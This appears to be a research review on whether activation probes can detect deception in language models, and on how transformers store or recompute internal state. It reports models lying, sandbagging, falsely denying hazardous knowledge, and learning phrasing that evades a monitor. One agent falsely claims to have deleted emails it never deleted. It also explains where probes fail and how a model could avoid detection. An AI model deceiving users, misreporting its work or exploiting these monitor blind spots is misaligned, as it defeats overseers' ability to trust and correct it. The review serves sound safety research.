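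In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness. In another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of conversation. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

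When the experimenters replayed a debate between two copies of the model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the representation reflects the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. The shift was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one. The experiment covered few conversations. It also can't show that the direction caused the answer, because the experimenters applied the probe after the answer had appeared.

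Such a reversal is worse for a monitor than a loss of signal, because a model that had reasoned its way to a false claim could receive a score indicating honesty for that claim.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Deception datasets differ in who is lying, about what, and under what instruction, so a probe that learned a feature that accompanies one kind of lie may fail on another. Natarajan and colleagues varied the pair of prompts in the Apollo recipe and found that the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B.

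With the standard pair, the mean AUROC across ten deception datasets was 0.689. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the researchers used the test results to choose. They also generated sixteen datasets with known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on twelve of these datasets but ranked among the top three probes on only eight.

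In one of their examples, a prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX. When the model truthfully admitted that Boeing knew, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. The researchers suspect that the standard probe treats a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would be a more realistic case of Jayabahu's prescribed answer.

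Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that open-weight models produce in several situations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct lies that need no special context, then tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a logistic probe at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model was instructed to persuade the user of something false about itself, but 0.56 when the model hid its knowledge of the user's gender.

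In another dataset, the model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. The probe's AUROC on this dataset was 0.13, so it usually scored the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Probes trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.94 to 0.95, but they read activations at a different position, after a follow-up question about deception. Their scores show that lies and truthful answers could be separated at that position, but not that the activations read by the first probe contained the signal.

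Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways, but the obedience tests suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe tracks compliance. Safety training encourages a model to withhold hazardous knowledge, so a false denial complies with that training and an honest admission doesn't. Such a probe would therefore score the honest admission as more deceptive than the false denial.

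Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had better evidence that the signal was available where their probe read. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. They then trained new probes on each of those datasets, restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

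| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test dataset's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, denial when questioned | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was present, but the role-play probe weighted the wrong directions. Next, Yoo and Skapars used labelled test examples to select between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions, but still trained the probe on role-play. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the first insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging.

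A developer facing an unknown kind of deception has no such labels, so the experimenters also had a language model describe each direction and judge which ones would generalise. Directions chosen this way gave 0.881 and 0.662, closing 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second. The study covers one model and one source of training data, and the experimenters did not test whether intervening on the chosen directions changed the model's behaviour.

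### Which examples count as deception

All these AUROCs measure how well a probe's scores match labels that may be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the examples labelled deceptive are sincere, and a perfect deception detector scores them just like the honest ones. Its measured AUROC would be 0.9, while a detector that merely recognised the prompt used for all the examples labelled deceptive would have an AUROC of 1.

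Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the labels in existing tests. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect's body deceives predators, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime, without any thought of what its owner believes. But a poker player bluffs because of the belief the bluff will create. One can tell these cases apart by changing what the target seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour adapts.

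The same question arises for a model that another team trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in harsher language. The harsher language could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues would expect a habit because the training was so narrow.

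Role-play creates a second difficulty, because labelling a reply as a lie assumes that the model took the scene to be real. One prompt from the MASK benchmark makes the model a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false statement, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

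A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the system prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. The same uncertainty about what the model believes affects the tests with flat-earthers and physicians. von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of what the default assistant would say, which is useful for catching harmful falsehoods. But if a probe's scores match the character's view instead, the probe might be correctly detecting what the model currently believes.

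Looking for lies instead of deception avoids having to judge the model's intentions, but it still requires knowing what the model believes, and it misses deception that uses only true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and checking those answers for lies. This could catch a misleading true statement if the model then lied about having misled anyone.

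Labels for deception are stronger when the model's written reasoning states its belief. Cooney and colleagues had such labels for the thirteen models they trained to lie, so doubtful labels probably don't explain why their probes did poorly on those models. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but warn that deception is labeled honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't reveal it, so the labels can't show whether a probe catches that kind of deception.

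A model's actions offer another check, because they can contradict what it says. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. They created 477 variants of 257 tasks, each with some pressure to mislead, such as an order from an apparent authority or a broken file. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted gone. Another model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled the misleading reports. Because the labels describe the reports, they don't establish whether the agent intended to mislead.

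Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to detect the deception. For explicit false claims, the AUROC was 0.979 on a test with 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, the probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

The experimenters replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that deceived. A model that reads an error message followed by a claim of success may register the contradiction without intending to deceive anyone. The probe is therefore closer to a monitor that reads text, and its score provides little information about what Gemini computed when it wrote the false report.

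### Three causes of a miss

A probe may miss a lie because it learned the wrong label. It tracks obedience, the prescribed answer or something else correlated with honesty, and fails when that no longer matches the truth. A sign of this failure is that a single direction works in both the old and the new context, but the original fitting did not find it. Jayabahu's frozen probe, which scored 0.986, is such a direction, as are those that Yoo and Skapars obtained by training on role-play with a better choice of components.

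The model's encoding may also change with context, so that the direction for "true" in one conversation represents something else in another. A probe fitted in the new context would then work, but no single direction would work in both. The drop to 0.282 when Jayabahu moved a probe from the stated bit to the inferred one and the reversals in Gemma's conversations may both be examples. But the Gemma probe could have been tracking "what this character would say" all along, which would make it another case of the wrong label.

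Finally, the information may be absent from the activations that the probe reads. If so, the AUROC should be near 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.006 is strong evidence that the activations contain something related to the truth. An AUROC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a probe can miss information that is there. To argue that it is absent, researchers need labelled examples from the context where the probe failed, and new probes that also fail there across many layers and positions.

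A model can escape a probe by keeping no stored state only if the information is absent at every point the probe could read. In Gemma, the inferred bit was unreadable at layer 16 but perfectly readable at later layers of the same forward pass.

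## What a transformer carries forward and what it works out again

A model that keeps denying something for several paragraphs may be reusing a stored result or recomputing the denial at every token, and the text would look the same either way. The clearest experiment on this difference compares networks that store a running count with networks that recompute it.

### One running count or many contributions

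Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on sequences that open with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token for each demonstration token and stop. The sequences contain no numerals, so the network has to learn quantity from the sequences alone. The experimenters held out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test generalisation, and trained the networks to more than 99% accuracy before analysing them.

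Some of the networks were recurrent (GRUs and LSTMs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes a single vector, its hidden state, to the next step, so that vector has to contain anything the network will need later. A transformer can instead look back at every earlier token.

In the recurrent networks, Grant and colleagues found a single count that rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state that gathers the count into one block of coordinates, then copied that block from one sequence into another. If a network with two responses left to write receives a count of five, it should write five more. On the version of the task with several kinds of demonstration token, GRUs behaved as the copied count predicted in 95% of cases and LSTMs in 99%. An account with separate counters for demonstrations and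 responses predicted behaviour in only 42% to 54% of cases.

The count was spread over many units. In one LSTM with 20 units, two closely tracked the count, but copying both into another sequence produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time. So this count is stored, explicit and distributed. It was harder to find when the demonstration and response tokens were the same symbol, and the GRU figure fell to 37%. A more flexible alignment raised that figure to 99%, but the same method could fit the two-counter account almost as well.

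The transformers, which had two layers with one attention head each, solved the task differently. At every step, they added up all the tokens' contributions again, with +1 for each demonstration token and −1 for each response token. With three demonstration tokens, the two methods work as follows.

| Tokens so far | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations and the trigger | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
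| One response | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Two responses | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Three responses | 1 − 1 = 0, so stop | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so stop |

When the experimenters swapped a single token's value, transformers with a standard way of encoding position behaved as this account predicts in 80% of cases. These models may have partly relied on a token's position, which gives a clue to the count. Models trained with meaningless filler tokens, which break the link between position and count, behaved as predicted in 94% of cases. When the experimenters tested for a running count after the first layer, they saw the predicted behaviour in only 11% to 13% of cases.

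### The substitution test

A method can fail to find a count because it assumes the wrong encoding. Grant and colleagues therefore also ran a cruder test that assumes nothing about the encoding. They stopped a transformer at a response token, replaced its *entire* first-layer output at that position with the output from another sequence, and let it continue.

Suppose the original sequence has three demonstrations and one response so far, and the replacement vector comes from a sequence with eight demonstrations and two responses. The model should write six more responses if the vector carries the running count, and two more if later positions work out the count from the tokens. The transformers followed the original sequence in 96.4% of cases, and in 94.9% when trained with filler tokens.

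Such a drastic swap has little effect because every later position adds up the contributions itself, and the replacement vector still contributes −1, since both vectors come from response tokens. Swapping the first layer's output is enough in these models because the second layer's output cannot reach other positions.

This rules out a stored count that later positions depend on. A count could still form for a moment at the current position, each time the model adds up the contributions. Whether it does depends on the details of the addition, which are simple enough to write out for one model in the study. It has a single layer, no information about position, no start or trigger token and only one kind of demonstration token. At a response token, its attention head computes

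output = (n_D s_D v_D + n_R s_R v_R) / (n_D s_D + n_R s_R)

where n_D and n_R are the numbers of demonstration and response tokens so far, s_D and s_R are the strengths with which the current token attends to each kind, and v_D and v_R are the vectors each kind contributes. Grant and colleagues added extra terms to this expression by hand and moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

Because attention weights sum to one, the output is an average that depends only on the ratio of n_D to n_R. Three demonstrations and one response give the same output as six and two, although two responses remain in the first case and four in the second. The current token is also the same, so every activation at that position is identical, and no probe, linear or otherwise, could read the number of remaining responses from those activations. The model can stop at the right point without that number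 because it only has to detect when the ratio reaches one, so a probe for "time to stop" could work perfectly. A start token or information about position would make the activations differ between the two cases, so the exact match is specific to the simplified model.

### One step per layer

The two-layer transformers could not have kept a running count even if that would have been the better solution. A running state obeys a rule of the form

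s_i = g(s_{i−1}, x_i)

where s_i is the state after token i, x_i is that token, and g is the update. A position can read only what earlier positions held as they entered the same layer. The starting state s₀ is available before the first layer, so s₁ can form in layer 1 at the earliest. The next position can use s₁ only in layer 2, which is where s₂ forms, and so on. Reaching s_t takes at least t layers. The counting task can run to 40 steps, and the models had two layers.

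The experiment therefore shows what transformers do when they have too few layers to keep a running state, but is weak evidence of what they would do with more layers. GPT-3's 96 layers would allow 96 such steps, still far too few to update a state at every token of a long conversation.

The proof assumes that each state can come only from the one just before it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe a way round this. They trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, most of them small, to follow 100 successive shuffles of three or five objects. Shuffles can be grouped in any way that keeps their order:

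a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of shuffles, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and ℓ layers can combine 2^ℓ shuffles. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ = 128, whereas applying one shuffle per layer would take 100 layers.

The models appear to do something close to this, and Li and colleagues found no sign that they simulate the shuffles step by step. The length of sequence for which a linear probe could read the final arrangement grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. Li and colleagues also changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the answer, and then restored the original activations over a stretch of positions at the start. In deeper layers, they had to restore a much longer stretch to recover the original answer, because the effect of the first shuffle had moved to later positions.

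Such a model does store results, since later positions read what earlier ones computed. Each stored result is the combined effect of a block of shuffles, and the arrangement of the objects appears only once a block extends back to the first shuffle. A probe that looks for the arrangement before then would miss it, even though the model has already done much of the computation.

Li and colleagues also found two kinds of model that solved the same task. One kind first works out parity, which is whether the shuffles so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps, and a linear probe could read parity from its middle layers. In the other kind, which tended to generalise better, a linear probe could read parity only at the final layer or not at all, even though the arrangement these models predict determines the parity. In some cases, the only difference in training between the two kinds was the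 order of the data. A probe can therefore find a variable in one model and miss it in another that solves the same task.

Much larger models still have trouble with long chains of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by the kind of assignment they would need in a computer program. The easiest only set a variable once, as in "let x = 4". Harder ones overwrite it with a new value, update it from its own old value ("x = x + 5"), or copy and swap variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as sequences grew longer, nearly to zero on the hardest problems. The benchmark scores only answers, so it can't show which internal method failed, but the results make it unlikely that these models have a reliable running state for arbitrary updates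 over long texts.

### Stored parts and answers worked out on demand

Large pretrained models have dozens of layers and handle far more varied tasks, and the evidence suggests that they store some information and recompute some. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B answers questions about what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown".

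The model stores markers at the word for each drink, recording whether the character, the object and the drink each came first or second in the story. The last token of the prompt receives the markers for the character and object named in the question. Attention matches these with the markers at the right drink and retrieves that drink's place in the order. A second lookup uses this place to fetch the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

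They located these steps by copying activations between stories. In one test the original answer was "coffee", and the activations came from a story whose answer was "tea". When they copied the last token's activations at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the answer to neither story. The copied activations must have held a pointer to the first drink, which the model then followed within the original story. Copying them after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the activations held the drink itself. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so the answer existed at this position only in the last third of the forward pass.

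On this account, the model stores who did what and works out what Bob believes when a question requires it. At layer 45, a probe trained to read the believed drink from the last token would find only a pointer, and the same pointer leads to different drinks in different stories. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But their main stories all follow one template, and they analysed only cases the model answered correctly.

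Representations of emotion show a similar pattern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Adding these directions to the activations changed the model's stated preferences among activities, so its behaviour depends on the directions.

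The emotion directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text, and no speaker's mood stayed active throughout. In stories with one calm and one upset person, activity along the "calm" direction rose again in later layers when a pronoun referred back to the calm person. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text refers to them.

Sofroniew and colleagues then searched for a probe that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant. They trained a logistic regression on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or had no occasion to show it. In held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe was right 76% of the time when choosing among 15 emotions, compared with about 7% by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers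 suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model encodes it nonlinearly or leaves it in the keys and values of earlier tokens until attention retrieves it.

This result complicates efforts to build a probe for a lasting intention to deceive. The search used the same kind of classifier as most deception probes, and anyone judging by the held-out score alone would have thought it had succeeded.

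Even a signal that lasts may be recomputed from new text rather than carried forward. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, a 2025 paper, reports that a probe could detect the user's original emotion in two small models' activations for up to 400 tokens into the reply. The signal faded over time, faster for positive emotions than for negative ones. But a sympathetic reply to a sad message contains many sympathetic words, so the model could pick up the emotion from the reply's own text at each new position.

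The same problem arises with planning. Sofroniew and colleagues read the emotion directions at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. These readings correlated at 0.87 with readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. This suggests that the model prepares the tone of its answer before the reply begins, although the comparison used only eight prompts. It doesn't show whether the model then retrieves the tone from the colon or works it out again from the user's message. Swapping the activations at the colon, as in the substitution test, could help distinguish the two.

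### What the cache keeps

DeLise and Cromelin also used their 512-position cache to compare storage with recomputation. In one condition, the model kept the keys and values it had cached while reading. In the other, it recomputed them from only the last 512 tokens of text. If later positions could rebuild everything useful from recent text, the model would do equally well in both conditions.

In one experiment, the code was introduced by the sentence "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", which had dropped out of the window by the time the code was the oldest token in it. Models that kept their cache chose the right code among four options in 95.8% of trials on average, compared with 40.2% for models that recomputed it. The cached entry for the code evidently contained the information that this was the secret code, which the token alone did not contain.

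When the code itself was ten positions outside the window, Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, still chose correctly in 96% of trials and Mistral 7B in 89%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56%, and the two Qwen models were close to chance. In the hardest condition, at least 512 filler tokens also separated the announcement of the code from the code. Glimmer averaged 62.9% in that condition and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three were near the 25% expected from guessing.

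With a window of W positions, each layer can move information W − 1 positions forward, so L layers can move it up to L(W − 1) positions, or 16,352 for 32 layers and a window of 512. Measured accuracy fell off at much shorter distances. These accuracies measure only behaviour, since DeLise and Cromelin did not identify which cached entries held the information. They note that a model may fail to answer even when some of the information remains.

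### Writing the state down

Writing down an intermediate result removes the limit of one step per layer, because the next forward pass can start from that result. What the model writes need not make sense to a human reader. Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, or it could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 by adding ten whenever it writes a number and subtracting ten whenever it reads one. Another program could leave out some of the numbers and recompute them on each run. All of these programs would reach the right answer. By analogy, a model could leave a step out of its written reasoning and recompute it every time, and the only trace of that step would be in the model's activations.

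Many chat systems delete the model's private reasoning between turns, which removes this form of storage as well. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* what a model can still keep secret when only the public conversation remains. In Hangman, the host picks a word and reveals its letters as the player guesses them. The host's answers must all fit that word, though the transcript leaves other words possible.

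The proof that a host with only the transcript can't do this compares two possible secret words. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", and both "cake" and "lane" fit everything said so far. The player guesses "k". The host must fill in the k if the word is "cake" and say there is none if it is "lane". But the model has only the transcript, which is the same in both cases, so it gives each reply the same probability whichever word is secret. Since each word allows only one correct reply, the model can't be certain to reply correctly in both cases, even if it answers at random.

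The proof has a gap that matters for deception. A model that always chose "cake" would recompute its secret from its weights each time, so it would answer consistently in every game without any memory, even though the transcript would leave other words open. The proof therefore covers only secrets that could have been different given the same transcript, such as a word the model picked at random or settled on in reasoning that the system then deleted. It doesn't cover the model that Cooney and colleagues trained to treat its user as a woman, because that belief is in the weights. It also doesn't cover a lie that follows from the conversation by a fixed rule.

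Baldelli and colleagues also tested the claim in practice. They had a model host Hangman for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether a particular candidate was the secret. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, without having given the word away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

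| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The existing memory systems hardly helped because they are designed to retrieve what was said in the conversation, and the secret was never mentioned there. Private reasoning worked but used about ten times as many tokens as the notes, which were usually under 100 tokens long. The gains varied more between models in a second task, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. With the same kind of notes, GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's rose only from 12% to 18%. Without notes, Qwen3 32B often gave the diagnosis away.

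In one form of failure, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several candidate words in the Hangman games without a private memory, which suggests that it hadn't chosen a particular word and was answering as if it had. If so, even a good probe would find no stable secret word from one turn to the next.

Deleting the reasoning text may leave traces of it in the cache. If a system removed the text but kept the cached entries for the public reply, those entries would have been computed while the reasoning was still in context. DeLise and Cromelin's results suggest that they could carry some of it forward. Recomputing the entries from the public transcript alone prevents this.

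### Models with a state of their own

Some newer designs add a persistent state to the network itself. Gated DeltaNet layers, which some language models use alongside or in place of attention, keep a matrix S and update it at each token:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

α_t controls how much of the old state survives. The rest of the update erases some of what the matrix held under the key k_t and writes the value v_t there, with β_t setting how strongly. This is a true running state that can advance one step per token within a single layer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows the effect on the same benchmark, in models trained directly on its problems. On the first three kinds of assignment, models with recurrent layers handled much longer sequences than they had trained on, while transformers failed to do so even on the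 easiest kind.

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, attached a state of 64 numbers to GPT-2 small and kept the original weights frozen. The state changes after each turn and adjusts how the model processes the next one. On a task that spreads evidence over four turns, the model reached 89.1% accuracy without seeing the earlier turns, compared with 88.0% for a version that saw the full text. Setting the state to zero or shuffling it cut accuracy substantially, so the model was using it. The model was much worse at carrying exact content forward. On a two-turn task with code words it had not seen in training, it rarely produced the right word.

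Such a state is easier to monitor because its location is known, but a probe on the residual stream may still miss what it holds. A Gated DeltaNet layer passes on only S_tᵀq_t, the part of the matrix that the current query q_t picks out. The rest stays in the matrix until a later token's query retrieves it, much as information stays in an ordinary transformer's cache.

### Where a probe would have to read

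A recomputed value still passes through the activations, but the layer where a probe can find it may vary. In Llama-3-70B, the believed drink reached the last token only after layer 52. In the shuffling models, the layer where the arrangement became readable depended on sequence length. A probe fixed at one layer could therefore work on short inputs but fail on long ones.

A stored result can be harder to find if no later token has retrieved it. A follow-up question may cause the model to retrieve it, but only if the question triggers the right lookup.

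A different problem arises when a model adds up many small contributions. Suppose a dozen features of a conversation each push it slightly towards answering "no", and together they produce a false denial. Their sum must exist somewhere in the model, because it determines the output, but it may represent only "answer no", and the same would be true of an honest denial. In the one-layer counting model, a probe could find the signal to stop but never the number of responses left. Similarly, a deception probe that reads this sum could predict the model's next word perfectly without being able to distinguish a false denial from an honest one.

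## The dispute over local and distributed representation

A false denial can seem hard to detect when it results from small contributions spread over many units. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether brains and artificial networks spread information this way. Their dispute bears on whether such spreading would hide a lie from a probe.

### Lasting connections and passing patterns

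*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that both sides still use. In a local representation, a network has one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, the network represents each thing with a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

A conventional computer keeps a file at an address and fetches it from there. A distributed memory instead stores an item by adjusting the strengths of the connections between a network's units, so that part of the item's pattern of activity will later bring back the rest. For example, the description "an actor, intelligent, a politician" activates some of the units, and the connections then activate the others. While a pattern is inactive, it doesn't exist anywhere in the network, and only the connection strengths remain. Each connection helps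 to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular memory.

Such a network therefore re-creates a pattern each time it recalls it, although the knowledge behind the pattern lasts. A language model likewise has lasting weights and temporary activations. Storage in the weights differs from storage at a token position. A deception probe reads only activations, so it depends on the model re-creating the relevant pattern, regardless of how the weights store the knowledge.

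Because distributed representations share connections, learning one fact also changes how a network responds to similar patterns. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will tend to infer that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a purely local network needs some extra process to generalise.

Damage also affects local and distributed representations differently. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which helped represent many words. It answered correctly 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. They also added noise to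 the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. The words left out of the retraining improved as well, which would not have happened if each word had a separate unit.

### The case for single units

The best-known local hypothesis, the grandmother cell hypothesis, takes its name from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students (Zimmer, 2009). In the story, a surgeon removes all the brain cells that represent a patient's overbearing mother. Afterwards the patient remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

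Serious versions of the hypothesis are less extreme. Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* that psychologists should prefer models with local units, and stressed that these models can also contain distributed representations. Page's later defence, *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (2017), defines a model of word recognition as localist if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. The unit may respond weakly to similar words, and the model may have several copies of it.

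Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, defended the idea for real brains in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His main evidence is that some neurons are highly selective, such as one in the human hippocampus that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that critics keep testing a theory nobody holds. For example, Chang and Tsao showed unfamiliar human faces to monkeys in 2017, found that about 200 neurons together encoded each face, and concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. But the hypothesis covers only familiar things, so no version of it predicts that a monkey has a cell for a human stranger.

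Page makes a similar complaint about an influential 1996 experiment, in which Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys. With two or three cells, they could tell which of about ten faces a monkey was looking at. With 11 to 13 cells, they could do so for about 100 faces at the same accuracy. If each cell had responded to only one face, the number of faces would have grown only in proportion to the number of cells. They concluded that the code was distributed.

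Page answers that a cell for one face can carry information about other faces. Suppose Page has a cell for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. It would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so its activity would help tell those two apart even though it represents neither. A dozen such cells would provide a dozen partly independent clues. Page simulated a localist network on 110 face images and reproduced the pattern that Abbott and colleagues had found.

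### What a selective unit can show

Selective responses don't establish that a code is local, any more than partial responses establish that it is distributed. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's 2010 reply to Bowers, discusses a neuron that responded strongly to one of 27 faces. The researchers who found it had recorded from 850 neurons, and nobody knows how it would have responded to a 28th face. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Other researchers estimated that, in the brain region that includes the hippocampus, a familiar object activates about two neurons in every thousand, which is still around 2 million neurons, and that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

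Plaut and McClelland also distinguish activity from knowledge. In an early model of reading, one unit stands for the word "time", and letter units feed into it. The word has a distributed representation among the letter units because it activates several of them, and each also serves other words. But the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the word unit's connections, so removing that unit removes the word from the model's vocabulary. Recording activity alone therefore doesn't reveal how the network holds its knowledge.

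Removing units is a more direct test, and it can show that a selective unit doesn't matter. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* describes a network that learned to sort trees from other things. Some of its units responded to only one category, but removing a subset of them left its performance unchanged. The paper also notes that, on the localist view, brain damage should sometimes leave a person unable to recognise one face but able to recognise everything else, and that no such case seems to be on record. A localist can reply that the brain keeps several copies of each unit, as Page's definition allows, but this makes removal a weaker test of the hypothesis.

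Localists also have difficulty deciding what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland ask whether Bowers has a neuron for the particular piece of toast he ate one morning, and if not, how a localist decides which differences between pieces of toast require separate units. Bowers replies that a unit is needed only for things a person can identify, so someone who can't tell one tulip on a table from another needs a unit for tulips in general but none for that particular tulip. This answers the objection that the brain would run out of neurons, but the localist must still specify the categories in advance.

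Plaut and McClelland prefer to let learning determine which kind of code a network uses. In an earlier exchange with Page, *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000), they suggested that networks tend to learn dense, overlapping codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud. The codes tend to be sparser and closer to local when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces. On this view, the same learning procedure can produce either kind of code, and there is no general answer to whether networks are local or distributed.

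The same cautions apply to a unit in a language model that is active during every lie in a test set. It may also be active during fiction or apologies, and the model may lie just as well without it.

### Whether a distributed network can hold a single belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon made a more radical claim in a philosophy paper, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that if human memory is distributed in a certain way, beliefs don't exist. They left open whether memory is distributed that way.

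Their argument starts from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed and that the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying, and people assume there is a fact about which one did. In this view, beliefs are separate states with particular meanings, and one can cause an action while another plays no part.

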